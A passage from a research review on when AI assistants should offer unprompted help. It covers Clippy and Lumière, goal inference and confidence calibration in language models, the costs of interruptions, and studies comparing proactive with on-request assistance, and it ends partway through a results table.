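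Repetition made this worse. *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, published by the computing historians' group SIGCIS, reports that experienced users found the Assistant condescending, while new users got tired of seeing the same suggestion repeatedly. It cites Pratley's remark that the Assistant was optimised for first-time use. This could help explain why, as Sinofsky recalls, the Assistant often won praise in early tests. People in a test session may be seeing a suggestion for the first time, and the session rarely lasts long enough for them to see it twenty times. A profile of the user's skills might have helped both new and experienced users.

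Other complaints had little to do with inference, so a paper clip with perfect timing might still have annoyed people. For his thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Stanford student Luke Swartz interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different on-screen agents. In The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, he calls the default paper clip "almost a textbook case of what not to do". He found that people's reactions could depend on what an agent was called, whether it looked like a character and whether it told jokes or had good manners.

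The evidence supports three specific lessons. A program shouldn't offer help just because it has recognised an activity, and it should remember what the user already knows or has turned down. Users should also be able to reduce its offers easily. Lumière put a slider for this on the offer itself, whereas Word users had to right-click the Assistant, open its options and clear a box labelled "Using features more effectively". The evidence doesn't support the broader conclusion that people hate unprompted help, because the Assistant combined crude triggers, a poor memory and a cartoon character, and nobody has shown how much each contributed to its unpopularity.

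### What language models can infer

Lumière's designers had to decide in advance which problems a user might have and which actions would be evidence of each. A language model needs much less preparation because, given an email or a screenshot, it can describe in ordinary words what the user seems to be doing.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes statements about a person and gives each one a confidence rating. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, it might state with full confidence that the user has been invited, and with 0.4 confidence that they need to buy or rent a suit. The system revises its statements as more evidence arrives. Like Lumière, it gives old evidence less weight over time, but a language model sets the rate. The statement "is a Ph.D. student" lasts much longer than "is debugging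 a memory leak".

In a test using the last 200 emails of each of 18 people, participants judged about 76% of the system's statements about them correct. Some statements were specific, such as that the person was annoyed by notifications from Academia.edu. Others would be true of most adults, such as that the person knew investments could lose money. One participant found that the system had taken a phishing email as evidence of their interests. Even a correct statement may not help an assistant decide what to do. Knowing that someone travels often doesn't show whether they want help with a trip this afternoon.

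Models do much worse at recognising the right moment. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models small enough to run on a personal computer, using recordings of computer use. Without adaptation, the models spotted only 8% to 19% of the moments when the user would have wanted help. Giving them an accurate description of the user's preferences improved their scores, but adapting them to examples of that user's reactions improved the scores more. Another language model, playing four types of user, decided when help was wanted, so these results are only a rough guide to real people.

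Models can also miss goals that a person takes for granted. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot to pay the rent without saying when or how. The user expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but the chatbot immediately empties their current account, which leads to overdraft fees.

Researchers gave language models planning puzzles in which some of a person's goals were hidden. The models could see the plan the person expected, which contained clues. The best performer, Qwen3.5-27B, found between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals with the better of two prompts, depending on the type of puzzle. It gave a complete list with no mistakes in only 15% to 56% of cases. None of the models asked a question, but this is weak evidence that they are reluctant to ask, because the prompts told them to name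 the goals. When other prompts told them to ask questions first, and another model answered in the person's place, their results improved greatly on some types of puzzle.

### Can an assistant trust its own confidence?

Horvitz's thresholds work only if the probabilities are calibrated, and the results for email were encouraging. Participants judged every statement with the highest confidence rating to be correct, and most of the inaccurate ratings were too low. Ratings that are too low make an assistant ask more often than it needs to, but it will seldom act on a mistake.

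Shaikh and colleagues also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence in each statement and the outcome (1 if the statement was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower is better. Their system scored 0.17, but giving every statement the same 76% confidence would have scored 0.18. By this measure, the separate ratings were only slightly more useful than the average, partly because many of them were too low. When the system couldn't look up and revise earlier statements, its accuracy was almost the same, but its Brier score rose to 0.36.

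They got these ratings by asking the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. They considered the alternative, using the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer, too often overconfident. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) supports this view. Two small models predicted whether people would like or dislike comments written in Luxembourgish, and both were overconfident. A simple statistical method was more accurate and better calibrated than either. The larger model was more accurate than the smaller one but less well calibrated, so a designer can't assume that a more accurate model gives more reliable confidence estimates. Training the models on the task reduced the problem substantially.

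Asking a model for its confidence can fail too. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when they were wrong. An assistant that acted when confident and asked when unsure could therefore have asked about the wrong cases. Guessing an author's age is a narrow task that has little to do with preferences, but the result shows that good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. Designers need to check an assistant's confidence against what its users go on to do.

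What an assistant should ask, if anything, also depends on why it is uncertain. The home assistant that An and colleagues imagine might be unsure whether to close the blinds. If it has no data on the person's habits, it could ask whether they usually want the blinds closed when the afternoon sun reaches the desk. If it has data on their habits but not on what they are doing now, it could ask whether they are working on the screen. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, it should wait for another reading. If two people in the house want different things, learning more about either of them won't resolve the conflict.

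### What if there is no goal yet?

Goal inference assumes that the user has a goal to infer. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, challenged this assumption in her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*. She argued that people rarely carry out a complete plan. They start with a rough idea and work out what to do in response to their circumstances. A canoeist might study some rapids and plan a way down, which helps them start in a good position, but once on the water they have to react to the current.

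Suchman had studied people struggling with a photocopier whose help system interpreted their actions as steps in a plan for the job. The machine could detect only a few actions, such as pressing a button. If someone made a mistake that looked like a correct step, the machine continued with its instructions, and the person assumed all was well. The hidden experts in the Lumière study had far more information than the photocopier, but they could be misled in a similar way.

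Recent research on chatbots gives Suchman some support. *Conversations in Space* (2026) reviews studies in which people struggled to state their goals precisely and refined them as they saw what the model produced. A program may therefore assign a probability of 80% to a goal that the user hasn't yet decided on.

A program can keep revising its estimate of what the user wants as the user acts. Lumière did this by giving older evidence less weight, and Shao and colleagues' assistant, Coco, does it by learning from users' reactions. Coco monitors the screen and counts a thumbs-up as a success and a dismissed suggestion as a mistake. It also looks back for times when it made no suggestion and the user then got stuck or asked for help. Ten people used Coco for a week, and its average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over that time.

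One of the researchers also examined what Coco had learned from their own week of use. By day 2, Coco treated a visible "TODO" as a cue to offer help. By day 5, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a "TODO" but not when they were scrolling through the document to check it. By day 7, it also distinguished between writing something new, where help was welcome, and adding verified material, which the researcher preferred to do alone. These rules fit Suchman's view that the meaning of an action depends on the situation. The improvement in the scores is harder to interpret because there was no comparison group, and some of it may have come from users learning what Coco was good for. The scores also missed occasions when people wanted help but didn't ask for it.

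Revision works well when what someone wants changes, but less well when they don't yet know what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks for an essay about a hard lesson and finds the draft's tone wrong. The assistant asks what tone they would like, but they can't say. After seeing one version that is too emotional and another that is too distant, they realise that they want something restrained but still personal. They couldn't have given this answer if asked at the start, because they didn't know it yet.

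Kim and colleagues trained models to help in these situations by having them talk to simulated users. A simulated user might begin by wanting a poem about an animal. It could then discover a preference for a pet, and later for a cat, only if the model suggested it or showed an example. The model earned a reward for each preference it helped the user discover. The trained models tended to offer several different options while the user was vague, then develop one of them as the user became more specific. In the simulations, they usually helped users discover more preferences than other models did. But the simulated users couldn't answer open questions about preferences they hadn't discovered, so the simulations can't show how often such questions fail with real people.

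A test with 75 people produced a smaller difference. Each person wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of the assistant. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model. If the groups were equal in size, that is a difference of one person. The third version, the original model with instructions to help people discover their intentions, did worse, at 72%. Participants complained that this version wasted time before starting the task, so exploring a person's wishes can annoy them.

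People really reversed a preference in only four of the 75 conversations. This suggests that their wishes mostly became more specific, which suits programs that revise their estimates. But the sessions averaged about 15 minutes, and people have more time to change their minds during a month-long project.

It is also unclear whether the assistant discovers a preference or creates one. Kim and colleagues assume that their users are already disposed to like certain things, but acknowledge that real people may form their intentions entirely through the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over them. A program can't distinguish the two cases, because in both the user sees an option and accepts it. Counting every acceptance as a correct guess would repeat the Excel experts' mistake.

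Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, note that an assistant can be well calibrated about the possibilities it considers and still leave out the one that matters. Lumière, for example, might have correctly inferred which of its 40 problems an Excel user had, but missed that the user needed a different program. Kaur and colleagues want assistants to point out things that users haven't thought of, within limits that depend on the assistant's role and on how easily people can correct its mistakes. They also warn that acting early can destroy the evidence that the assistant misunderstood the task. If an assistant books the fastest route for a holiday, the user may never learn about a slower train along the coast they would have preferred, and so has no reason to complain. Looking at both routes before booking would take the user a few seconds and give them a chance to find out what they want.

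## What does an interruption cost, and when should help wait?

Interruptions slow people down, annoy them and cause mistakes, and how much harm they do depends on what the person is doing at the time. Help should wait when interrupting now would harm the user more than the delay would. Even if an assistant correctly guesses what someone wants, offering it in the middle of a calculation can do harm, when the same offer ten seconds later would have been welcome.

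### During a task or just after it

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, measured how much the timing of an interruption matters. They gave 50 people a series of tasks that took about 30 seconds each, such as adding four numbers or answering questions about a short passage. Every so often another task covered the screen, and the person had to choose a headline for a news story or decide whether to trade some shares. This interruption appeared about halfway through a task for half of the people, and when they clicked "finished" for the other half.

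Interruptions partway through a job slowed people down by between 3% (filling in a form) and 27% (counting words), not including the time spent on the interruption. Interruptions between jobs didn't measurably slow people down. People interrupted partway through also made twice as many mistakes as those interrupted between jobs, about two in every ten jobs instead of one. They rated their annoyance 31% to 106% higher, depending on the job, and their anxiety rose by 11.7 points on a scale from 20 to 80, compared with 6.3 points for the other group.

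The extra mistakes occurred across all the jobs, not just the interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people were reserving some attention for the next interruption. If so, an assistant that interrupts often can make people work worse even between interruptions.

The evidence about speed is weaker than the evidence about mistakes and annoyance. It comes from comparing interrupted and uninterrupted jobs within one group. The two groups didn't differ significantly in total time, which Bailey and Konstan attribute to large differences in speed between individuals.

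The wait was also unusually short in this experiment. The next break was about 15 seconds away, and the software could detect it because the person clicked a link. Someone writing a report may not finish for hours, so an assistant would have to find smaller breaks within the task. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey modeled tasks using techniques from research on how people perceive events, then measured the effects of interrupting at different moments within them.

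### Getting back to work

Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of 27 people at work for two weeks. Email alerts arrived about four times an hour, and people switched to their email within 15 seconds for 41% of them. After going to their email, they took an average of 9 minutes 33 seconds to return to any of the programs they had left. If they had responded to the alert at once, another 16 minutes 33 seconds passed before they resumed the work itself. The corresponding delays for instant messages were shorter, at 8 minutes and about 11 minutes. Most people seemed unaware of how long they spent away.

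These figures show how long people stay away once they leave a task. They don't show how much of the 26 minutes people lose because of an email alert, since the study had no comparison group working without alerts. The times also varied enormously, so a few very long absences probably raised the averages. Some of the time went on email that people would have had to answer anyway. When people ignored an alert at first and went to their email later, they took about as long to resume their work (15 minutes 50 seconds) as when they went immediately. Everyone Iqbal and Horvitz interviewed also said that they habitually checked their email without any alert.

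Software can make it easier to return to interrupted work. People went back sooner to windows that were more than 75% visible than to windows that were mostly hidden, which suggests that seeing the unfinished work reminded them of it. Sometimes a reminder matters far more than the timing of the interruption. *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 1999) describes a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit who stopped their preflight checklist to talk to an air traffic controller. They never went back to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed. The controller had new taxiing instructions and a warning about wind shear, so delaying the message might not have been safe.

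### Weighing the delay against the interruption

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, worked out how software could decide whether to tell someone about a new email. The thresholds for acting, asking and waiting compare options at a single moment. This calculation adds the cost of time passing:

NEVA = EVTA − ECA

NEVA is the net expected value of the alert, and the software should send the alert if NEVA is positive. EVTA is the expected value of telling the user now instead of letting them find the message later. ECA is the expected cost of interrupting them.

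The software calculates EVTA by estimating the cost of each minute of delay, which Horvitz and colleagues call the message's expected criticality, and multiplying it by the number of minutes the alert would save. To calculate ECA, it multiplies the cost of an alert in each possible state of attention by the probability that the user is in that state, then adds the results.

Suppose the plumber writes that he can come at two o'clock today if the owner replies soon. The numbers here are invented. The software gives the message a 50% chance of being urgent. A minute's delay costs 10 cents if it is urgent and 1 cent if it isn't, so the expected criticality is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 cents a minute. The owner would normally look at the inbox in about 20 minutes, so the alert is worth 20 × 5.5 = 110 cents.

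An alert costs the owner 200 cents during focused writing and 20 cents while browsing. The software can't be sure which they are doing, so it uses probabilities:

| | Owner is probably browsing | Owner is probably writing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of focused writing | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cost of the alert (ECA) | 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 20 = 38 | 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 20 = 182 |
| Value of the alert (EVTA) | 110 | 110 |
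| Net value (NEVA) | +72 | −72 |

The software should therefore send the alert in the first case and stay quiet in the second.

However, people who are concentrating may also check their email less often. If the owner would go 40 minutes without checking while writing, the alert would be worth 220 cents and the software should send it. An assistant that goes quiet whenever someone is busy would hold back some alerts that are worth sending.

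It may also be best to wait for a better moment. Suppose the owner is browsing but will take a break in five minutes, when an alert would cost almost nothing. Interrupting now costs 38 cents and avoids only five minutes of delay, worth 27.5 cents. Horvitz and colleagues allow for this by having the software measure the delay until the user's attention is likely to be free, instead of until the user would check the inbox.

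One alert can also cover several messages. If a second email worth 110 cents arrives while the owner is writing, and one alert about both would cost 200 cents, the two emails together justify an alert, though neither does alone. Horvitz and colleagues point out that adding up the values can exaggerate the benefit, because several messages in a row may be about the same thing.

The simple formula treats every minute of delay as equally harmful, but the harm often depends on when the delay occurs. If the plumber gives the two o'clock slot to someone else at noon, a reply at 11.59 is far more useful than one at 12.01, and further delay does little harm. Horvitz and colleagues recognised that the harm could change over time, but used a constant rate to keep the calculation manageable.

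### How well can software judge urgency and attention?

Horvitz and colleagues built a family of prototypes called Priorities to estimate the urgency of email. The clues the software used included who had sent a message, whether the user was the only recipient, phrases such as "as soon as possible", references to past events, and signs of junk mail, such as "Free!". In one test, one of the researchers scored 200 of their own messages for urgency, and the scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the software's estimates. This is a very good result, but it comes from one person who helped to design the system.

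Many people at Microsoft tried an early version of Priorities. It sorted their mail by urgency, played different sounds for different levels, and could forward important messages to a mobile phone or pager when the user had been away from the office long enough.

Judging attention required much more information about the person. The researchers used a Bayesian network, as Lumière had, to estimate the probability of states such as focused writing, casual conversation and travel. The evidence included the user's calendar, location, deadlines, mouse and keyboard activity, and sounds in their office. For example, voices picked up by a microphone during a scheduled meeting would raise the probability that the user was attending it. A more advanced prototype, Priorities-Attend, combined these estimates with urgency to calculate the net value of an alert.

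Horvitz and colleagues don't report how accurately the network judged attention, so the 0.9 correlation supports only the urgency part of the calculation. Attention is also harder to check than urgency, because a pause in typing is as ambiguous here as it was for Lumière.

LookOut needed a much simpler estimate, of how long to wait before offering help with an email. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar or started scheduling on their own. The delay rose with message length along an S-shaped curve. It changed little among short messages, rose quickly among medium ones and levelled off for long ones, perhaps because people skim those. In his published example, the delays lasted seconds. LookOut came with a standard timing model, but it could also learn a user's own timing or wait for a fixed period the user chose.

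This is a sensible way to avoid interrupting someone mid-sentence, and it requires only the message's length and a clock. But the study measured when people chose to start scheduling, and didn't test whether they found an offer at that moment less annoying than an earlier one.

### Who should choose the moment?

Software doesn't have to choose the moment by itself. McFarlane imagined someone chatting to a passenger while supervising a robot that drives the car. When the robot needs a decision, there are four ways to arrange the interruption:

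- *Immediate.* The robot insists that the person stop talking and deal with it.
- *Negotiated.* It signals that it needs them, and they decide when to respond.
- *Mediated.* It contacts another device, which picks the moment.
- *Scheduled.* It interrupts only at set times, such as every 15 minutes.

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) reports in full an experiment that compared these methods with 36 people. Participants played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. Each jumper had to bounce three times, in three different places, to survive. The computer interrupted the game with puzzles in which participants matched a shape by its form or colour. The puzzles covered the game, which carried on out of sight. Each round lasted four and a half minutes and had 59 jumpers and 80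 puzzles.

In the immediate version, each puzzle appeared as soon as it was due. In the negotiated version, the screen flashed for about a seventh of a second and the player pressed a key when ready. The mediator held puzzles back while there were many jumpers on the screen, up to a limit. The scheduled version presented the waiting puzzles every 25 seconds. McFarlane used nine measures of performance, covering accuracy, effort, completeness and speed, and also asked people which version they preferred. These were the main differences:

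| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Jumpers saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Fewest switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Fewest wrong matches | The other three, about equal | Immediate |
| Most puzzles completed | Immediate and mediated | Negotiated and scheduled |
| Shortest delay in completing puzzles | Immediate | Negotiated and scheduled |
| Players' preference | Negotiated and mediated | Immediate and scheduled |

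McFarlane concluded that negotiation was the best method overall, but that interruptions should be immediate when small delays in dealing with them matter. Negotiation's drawback was that people put the puzzles off and didn't use the extra time to solve them more carefully. The players' habit of finishing one more catch before turning to a puzzle could be dangerous for the robot driver.

The mediator reduced wrong matches and switches compared with immediate interruption, but there was no statistically significant increase in the number of jumpers people saved. This is stronger evidence against a crude mediator than against prediction in general, because the software only counted the jumpers and didn't consider whether one was about to hit the ground, which the player could see at a glance.

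People also differed in which method suited them. Players tended to save the most jumpers in the version they liked best. But their answers to a questionnaire about how well they handled interruptions did not predict their scores. Designers may therefore learn more by letting people try several settings than by asking them how well they handle interruptions.

The game was artificial, and its instructions gave both tasks equal importance, so a designer can't use it to predict how long an office worker would ignore a flashing icon. But it compares the methods on the same task, which Horvitz and colleagues' paper doesn't do.

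### Timing help without watching people

One objection to predicting attention is that it requires surveillance. A program that listens to an office, follows its user's location and records their typing could also show an employer who was working. As a precaution, Iqbal and Horvitz's logger shortened window titles and recorded only certain keystrokes, such as full stops and the shortcuts for saving and pasting. But it also sent its logs to a server. Several participants said they had forgotten it was running, which is good for a study of natural behaviour but shows how easily people stop noticing that software is monitoring them.

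Fixed schedules avoid the problem because they need no information about what the user is doing. They work well for messages that can wait. If an assistant delivers email every two hours, a message waits one hour on average. Using the numbers from the earlier example, that delay would cost 60 cents for an ordinary message and 600 cents for an urgent one. Interrupting focused writing would cost 200 cents, so holding back the ordinary message is better than interrupting, but holding back the urgent one is worse. The schedule in McFarlane's experiment did badly partly because his puzzles came during a fast game, where being away for a batch of them could hurt the player's results.

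Quiet hours give users more control. Someone who writes best in the morning can block all offers of help until eleven, without letting software track their habits. But they have to predict their own day, and a cancelled meeting or an emergency can make the setting wrong.

A good compromise is to estimate how urgent a message is without estimating the person's attention. The mail program already has the message, so it can let urgent ones through during quiet hours without using a microphone or recording keystrokes. For everything else, it can show a small mark that the user opens when ready, much like McFarlane's negotiated method. An assistant can also treat events within its own program, such as the user sending an email, as signs that a task has ended. These methods will miss some good moments to interrupt, but there is little evidence here that monitoring the whole office would find enough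 extra ones to justify the loss of privacy.

### Waiting as a decision

Some designs from 2026 treat waiting as an action with consequences. *See, Foresee, Act* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop assistant that uses video of customers who haven't asked for help. It can greet them, ask a question, give information, recommend a product or hold back, and it predicts what would happen after each option before choosing. For a customer who is comparing products, holding back lets them explore freely but may leave them unsure which to buy.

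In a test with 509 examples, the system chose the preferred option 63.65% of the time. When the researchers removed only its prediction of what would happen if it held back, accuracy fell to 47.94%, although it could still choose to hold back. This suggests that the system needed to predict the results of holding back as well as have the option to do so. But most of the data was synthetic, and the "right" answers came from rules and expert review, not from real customers' reactions. Two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored higher, at about 69% and 70%, so a system may not need this design to choose well.

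*Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) deals with what happens while an assistant waits. Suppose a user mentions an interview tomorrow, and the assistant prepares a good-luck message to send in the morning. If the user then says the interview is off, a simple timer would still send the message.

Yang's design keeps a list of two kinds of pending actions. A "Send" action contains a draft and suits a message due shortly. A "Reconsider" action contains only a time and a reason to think again, and suits a follow-up hours or days later, when a draft might be out of date. When either kind is due, a language model reviews it alongside everything the user has said since, and must approve, rewrite, postpone or cancel it. If the user sends another message during this review, the software discards the decision and starts again.

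Users can inspect the pending actions and the reasons for them, and cancel planned contact. Separate rules enforce quiet hours and limit how often the assistant may write. Users can therefore control help before it arrives, whereas an undo button works only afterwards. Yang built a working prototype and demonstrated it with the interview example, but didn't test whether people would check the pending actions or find the messages better timed.

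Users can turn on a limit to how long the assistant stays silent, but this works against the rest of the design. Once the limit passes, the assistant must send something as soon as the other rules allow, even if it has nothing useful to say. Yang included the limit so that a conversation wouldn't stall for ever, which might suit someone who wants regular company. Under Horvitz and colleagues' formula, the assistant wouldn't send a message that wasn't worth the interruption, no matter how long it had been silent.

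## Does unprompted help from current AI assistants improve people's work?

Unprompted help has improved people's work in some short experiments, but there is little evidence that it works better than the same help on request. Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 compared the two. In one, people did better work with the unprompted assistant, but it could see their code and the on-request assistant couldn't. In the other two, people with unprompted help finished no faster or got no further.

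### Students writing code

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) had 18 students program with three versions of an assistant. The first answered only when asked. The second could also start a conversation in response to something the student did in the editor or after a pause in typing. The third did the same, but also showed when and where in the code it was working.

The students finished no faster with unprompted help, though with only 18 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. They spent less time reading the assistant's replies, but the unprompted help disrupted their work more. Showing them what the assistant was doing reduced the disruption. Students also worried about losing control of the work, whether the code was still theirs and how well they understood it.

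The students disliked offers that followed a pause, which was an ambiguous clue for Lumière too.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Need Help?*, got better results with 65 students. Each student coded for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one that also made suggestions. Some tasks involved adding features to a program for an online store, and others using an unfamiliar software package. The second assistant made suggestions when the student had been idle for five seconds, at most once every 20 seconds, and immediately if the code produced an error. Suggestions appeared in the chat panel as one-line summaries that the student could open or ignore.

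Each student tried one of three versions of this assistant. The second could also show how a suggestion would change the student's code. The third was deliberately pushy, waiting 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20 and offering five at a time instead of three.

| Version | Increase in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
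| Suggestions with previews | 12.1% | 80% |
| Frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

The pushy version improved the students' results about as much as the version with previews did. But fewer than half of the students preferred it to ordinary chat, and many of the others found it distracting or annoying.

The experiment's main weakness is that the ordinary chat assistant had no access to the student's code. One student called it "pretty useless" because it had no information about the task. The suggesting versions also had a button for requesting suggestions, which students in the first two groups pressed about two or three times per task. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from access to the code, and would have appeared even if the assistant had always waited for a request. A fairer comparison would give both assistants the same information.

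One result is harder to explain this way. The instructions told students to write tests for their code, but on the store tasks, 13.3% of the programs included tests when students had ordinary chat, compared with 33.3% when they had suggestions. Students with ordinary chat could have asked it for tests. Unprompted help has its clearest advantage in cases like this, because people don't ask for things that haven't occurred to them.

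### Developers at work

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested unprompted help outside the laboratory. For five days, 15 professional developers did their usual work in Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains, which supported the study and employed two of the researchers. An assistant offered advice on code quality at three moments:

- after a commit, when the developer saves a finished piece of work to the project's history
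- after the developer gave the editor's AI a vague instruction
- after the developer rejected an edit that the AI had made

Developers opened 52% of the assistant's offers after a commit and 46% after a vague instruction. After a rejected edit, they opened only 31% and dismissed 62%. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement". The pattern fits the earlier interruption experiments, in which people coped better with interruptions between jobs than during them. But the offers differed in content as well as timing. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished work, while after a rejected edit it offered more help to a developer who had just rejected its help.

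Opening an offer only displayed the advice, so the 52% doesn't measure how much advice developers used. Kuo and colleagues didn't collect any code, to protect the developers' privacy, so they couldn't check whether its quality improved. In a survey afterwards, about ten of the 15 developers said the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but only four considered the suggestions reliable. One developer copied the suggestions by hand because the assistant had messed up the file.

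The share of offers that developers opened stayed about the same throughout the five days. Kuo and colleagues conclude that the reviews after commits didn't become less useful with repetition. However, the number of computers on which people used the assistant fell from 18 to 8. If those who disliked it stopped using it first, the share could have stayed level even as the average developer lost interest.

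Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to accept or copy an unprompted suggestion, compared with 101.4 seconds for one they had requested. Pu and colleagues' students also spent less time reading unprompted replies. These differences are weak evidence that unprompted suggestions are easier to understand. Most unprompted suggestions in Fleet were edits that the developer could apply with a click, while 42% of requested ones were examples to adapt. People may also have asked for help mainly with harder problems.

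### Letting people set the trigger

In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) varied only how the help started. They gave 66 people Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid until a red car can get out. A third of the players had no help, a third could get it by pressing a button, and the rest chose before each puzzle how long they had to be idle before help arrived.

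In both groups with help, a search algorithm took over the board and made as many moves as the player had chosen. Players started each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent every second and five cents for every move the algorithm made. Their bonus was the average amount they had left per puzzle.

All three groups got about equally far. The players with timers finished with less money than those who had no help, yet they rated the help 5.0 out of 7 for usefulness, while players with a button rated it 4.1. The difference in ratings was statistically significant only after Luo and colleagues adjusted for how much help players had used or how far they had got, so it is suggestive at best.

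Help from the timer is only partly unprompted, because the player asked for it in advance and chose the conditions. This may explain why a pause worked better as a trigger for these players than for the students in Pu and colleagues' study. Someone who sets the timer to ten seconds knows that help will arrive after a ten-second pause and can prevent it by moving a car.

*Facilitating Proactive and Reactive Guidance for Decision Making on the Web* (Huang and Narechania, 2026) describes WebSeek, a browser extension that helps people collect and analyse data from web pages. WebSeek uses a more specific trigger. When a user has filled in a couple of cells in a table, it shows the likely contents of the next ones in faint text, and the user presses Tab to accept them. It puts bigger suggestions, such as combining two tables, in a side panel.

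In a trial, 15 students used WebSeek to check a news story about Olympic medals and to choose a computer monitor. They accepted suggestions inside the table in 82.8% of sessions, but used the side panel in 13.8%. They typed requests in 86.2% of sessions and spent about two-thirds of their time working by hand. On average, they rated their sense of control above 5.5 out of 7 for both tasks.

The students may have ignored the side panel because it was out of the way, or because deciding whether to combine two tables takes more thought than deciding whether to accept a product name. The trial can't separate these explanations. Twelve of the 15 students reached the right conclusion about the medals, but there was no comparison group, so we don't know how many would have done so with an ordinary spreadsheet.

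### Detecting when people are struggling

Software might choose better moments to help if it had better evidence than a pause. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 people who answered factual questions, such as how a turbocharger works. A sensor measured electrical changes in their skin, which reflect arousal, and the software tracked their mouse movements. The software learned each person's signs of difficulty and offered explanations from a language model.

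Everyone tried three versions, which adjusted their timing towards signs of difficulty, away from them or at random. With the first version, accuracy rose from 41% to 62%, and the share of occasions when the software missed someone's need for help fell from 50.9% to 22.9%. People also rated this version as more efficient and dependable.

This is good evidence that timing matters. But the experiment had no version in which people asked for help, so it can't show that the sensor was better than a help button. Even the well-timed version missed more than a fifth of the occasions when people needed help. Liu and colleagues designed the assistant for surveys, where more correct answers aren't always an improvement, because a survey meant to find out what people know would partly record what the assistant had told them.

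### Which triggers worked, and for whom?

Commits and half-filled columns seem to be better triggers for unprompted help than pauses. A commit shows that the person has just finished something and may be ready to review it. A half-filled column shows what the person is doing and will probably do next. A pause doesn't show whether the person has finished something or what they are working on. This conclusion is tentative because it mostly comes from comparing different tools and people.

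People also wanted different things from the same tool. In Kuo and colleagues' study, one developer wanted a keyboard shortcut for requesting help, while another wanted the chat to open without asking first. In Luo and colleagues' study, among the players who had no help, 10 of the 12 who planned their moves said they would prefer to ask for it, and 5 of the 9 who worked by trial and error wanted it to appear after failed attempts.

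Experience may matter less than working style. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit between students who knew more and less Python, the programming language used in the tasks, or between frequent and infrequent users of AI tools. Women benefited more than men, but the experiment wasn't designed to explain why. These groups are small, so a designer would do better to let people adjust the triggers than to guess from their background.

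### How do models learn when help is wanted?

One way to train a model to offer help is to teach it which offers people accept. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, in which Lu and colleagues (2024) trained agents to propose tasks after observing a user's activity. People marked proposals as acceptable or not, and a second model learned from these labels to judge further proposals. The trained agents achieved an F1 score of 66.47%.

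Counting accepted offers doesn't show when users needed help but weren't offered any, so Fu and colleagues trained their model with a broader objective. It includes a reward for staying silent when the user doesn't need help, and penalties for staying silent when they do and for disrupting them.

Two assistants with similar F1 scores can also differ greatly in how annoying they would be. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) describes ProAgent, an assistant that watches video and decides when to offer help. In a test where the assistants knew only their general responsibilities, ProAgent raised a false alarm every five or six minutes (0.18 a minute), while a rival called LiveStar raised one about every eight seconds (7.65 a minute). Yet ProAgent's F1 score was only 1.47 points higher. When the instructions specified what kind of help to give,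 ProAgent still scored only 42.43%.

False alarms and missed help therefore need separate counts. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants that operate a phone, includes examples of both. One simulated user checks the weather in Beijing every morning at about 8:10, and the assistant fails to open the forecast. Another gets a text from Bob, who has a new number, and the assistant starts updating the contact list. The test counts this as a false alarm because the user has no habit of saving contacts. Many people would welcome the update, though, so the count depends heavily on what the designers consider a good reason to help.

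Pei and colleagues studied the errors of ten models from 2025 and 2026 by having twenty annotators judge 8,000 responses. The researchers created simulated email, calendars, chats, contacts and wallets for 50 invented people, with eight stories for each. In one kind of story, a calendar entry shows an upcoming trip, and the model has to look through the person's files to find out what supplies they need and whether it may buy any. These facts might justify a reminder but not a purchase. At different points in the stories, the models could look things up and then either act or do nothing.

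These are the results for six of the models, as percentages of all their responses. A response could be both too early and excessive:

| Model | Did nothing | Missed needed help by doing nothing | Too early | Excessive | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 72.9% |
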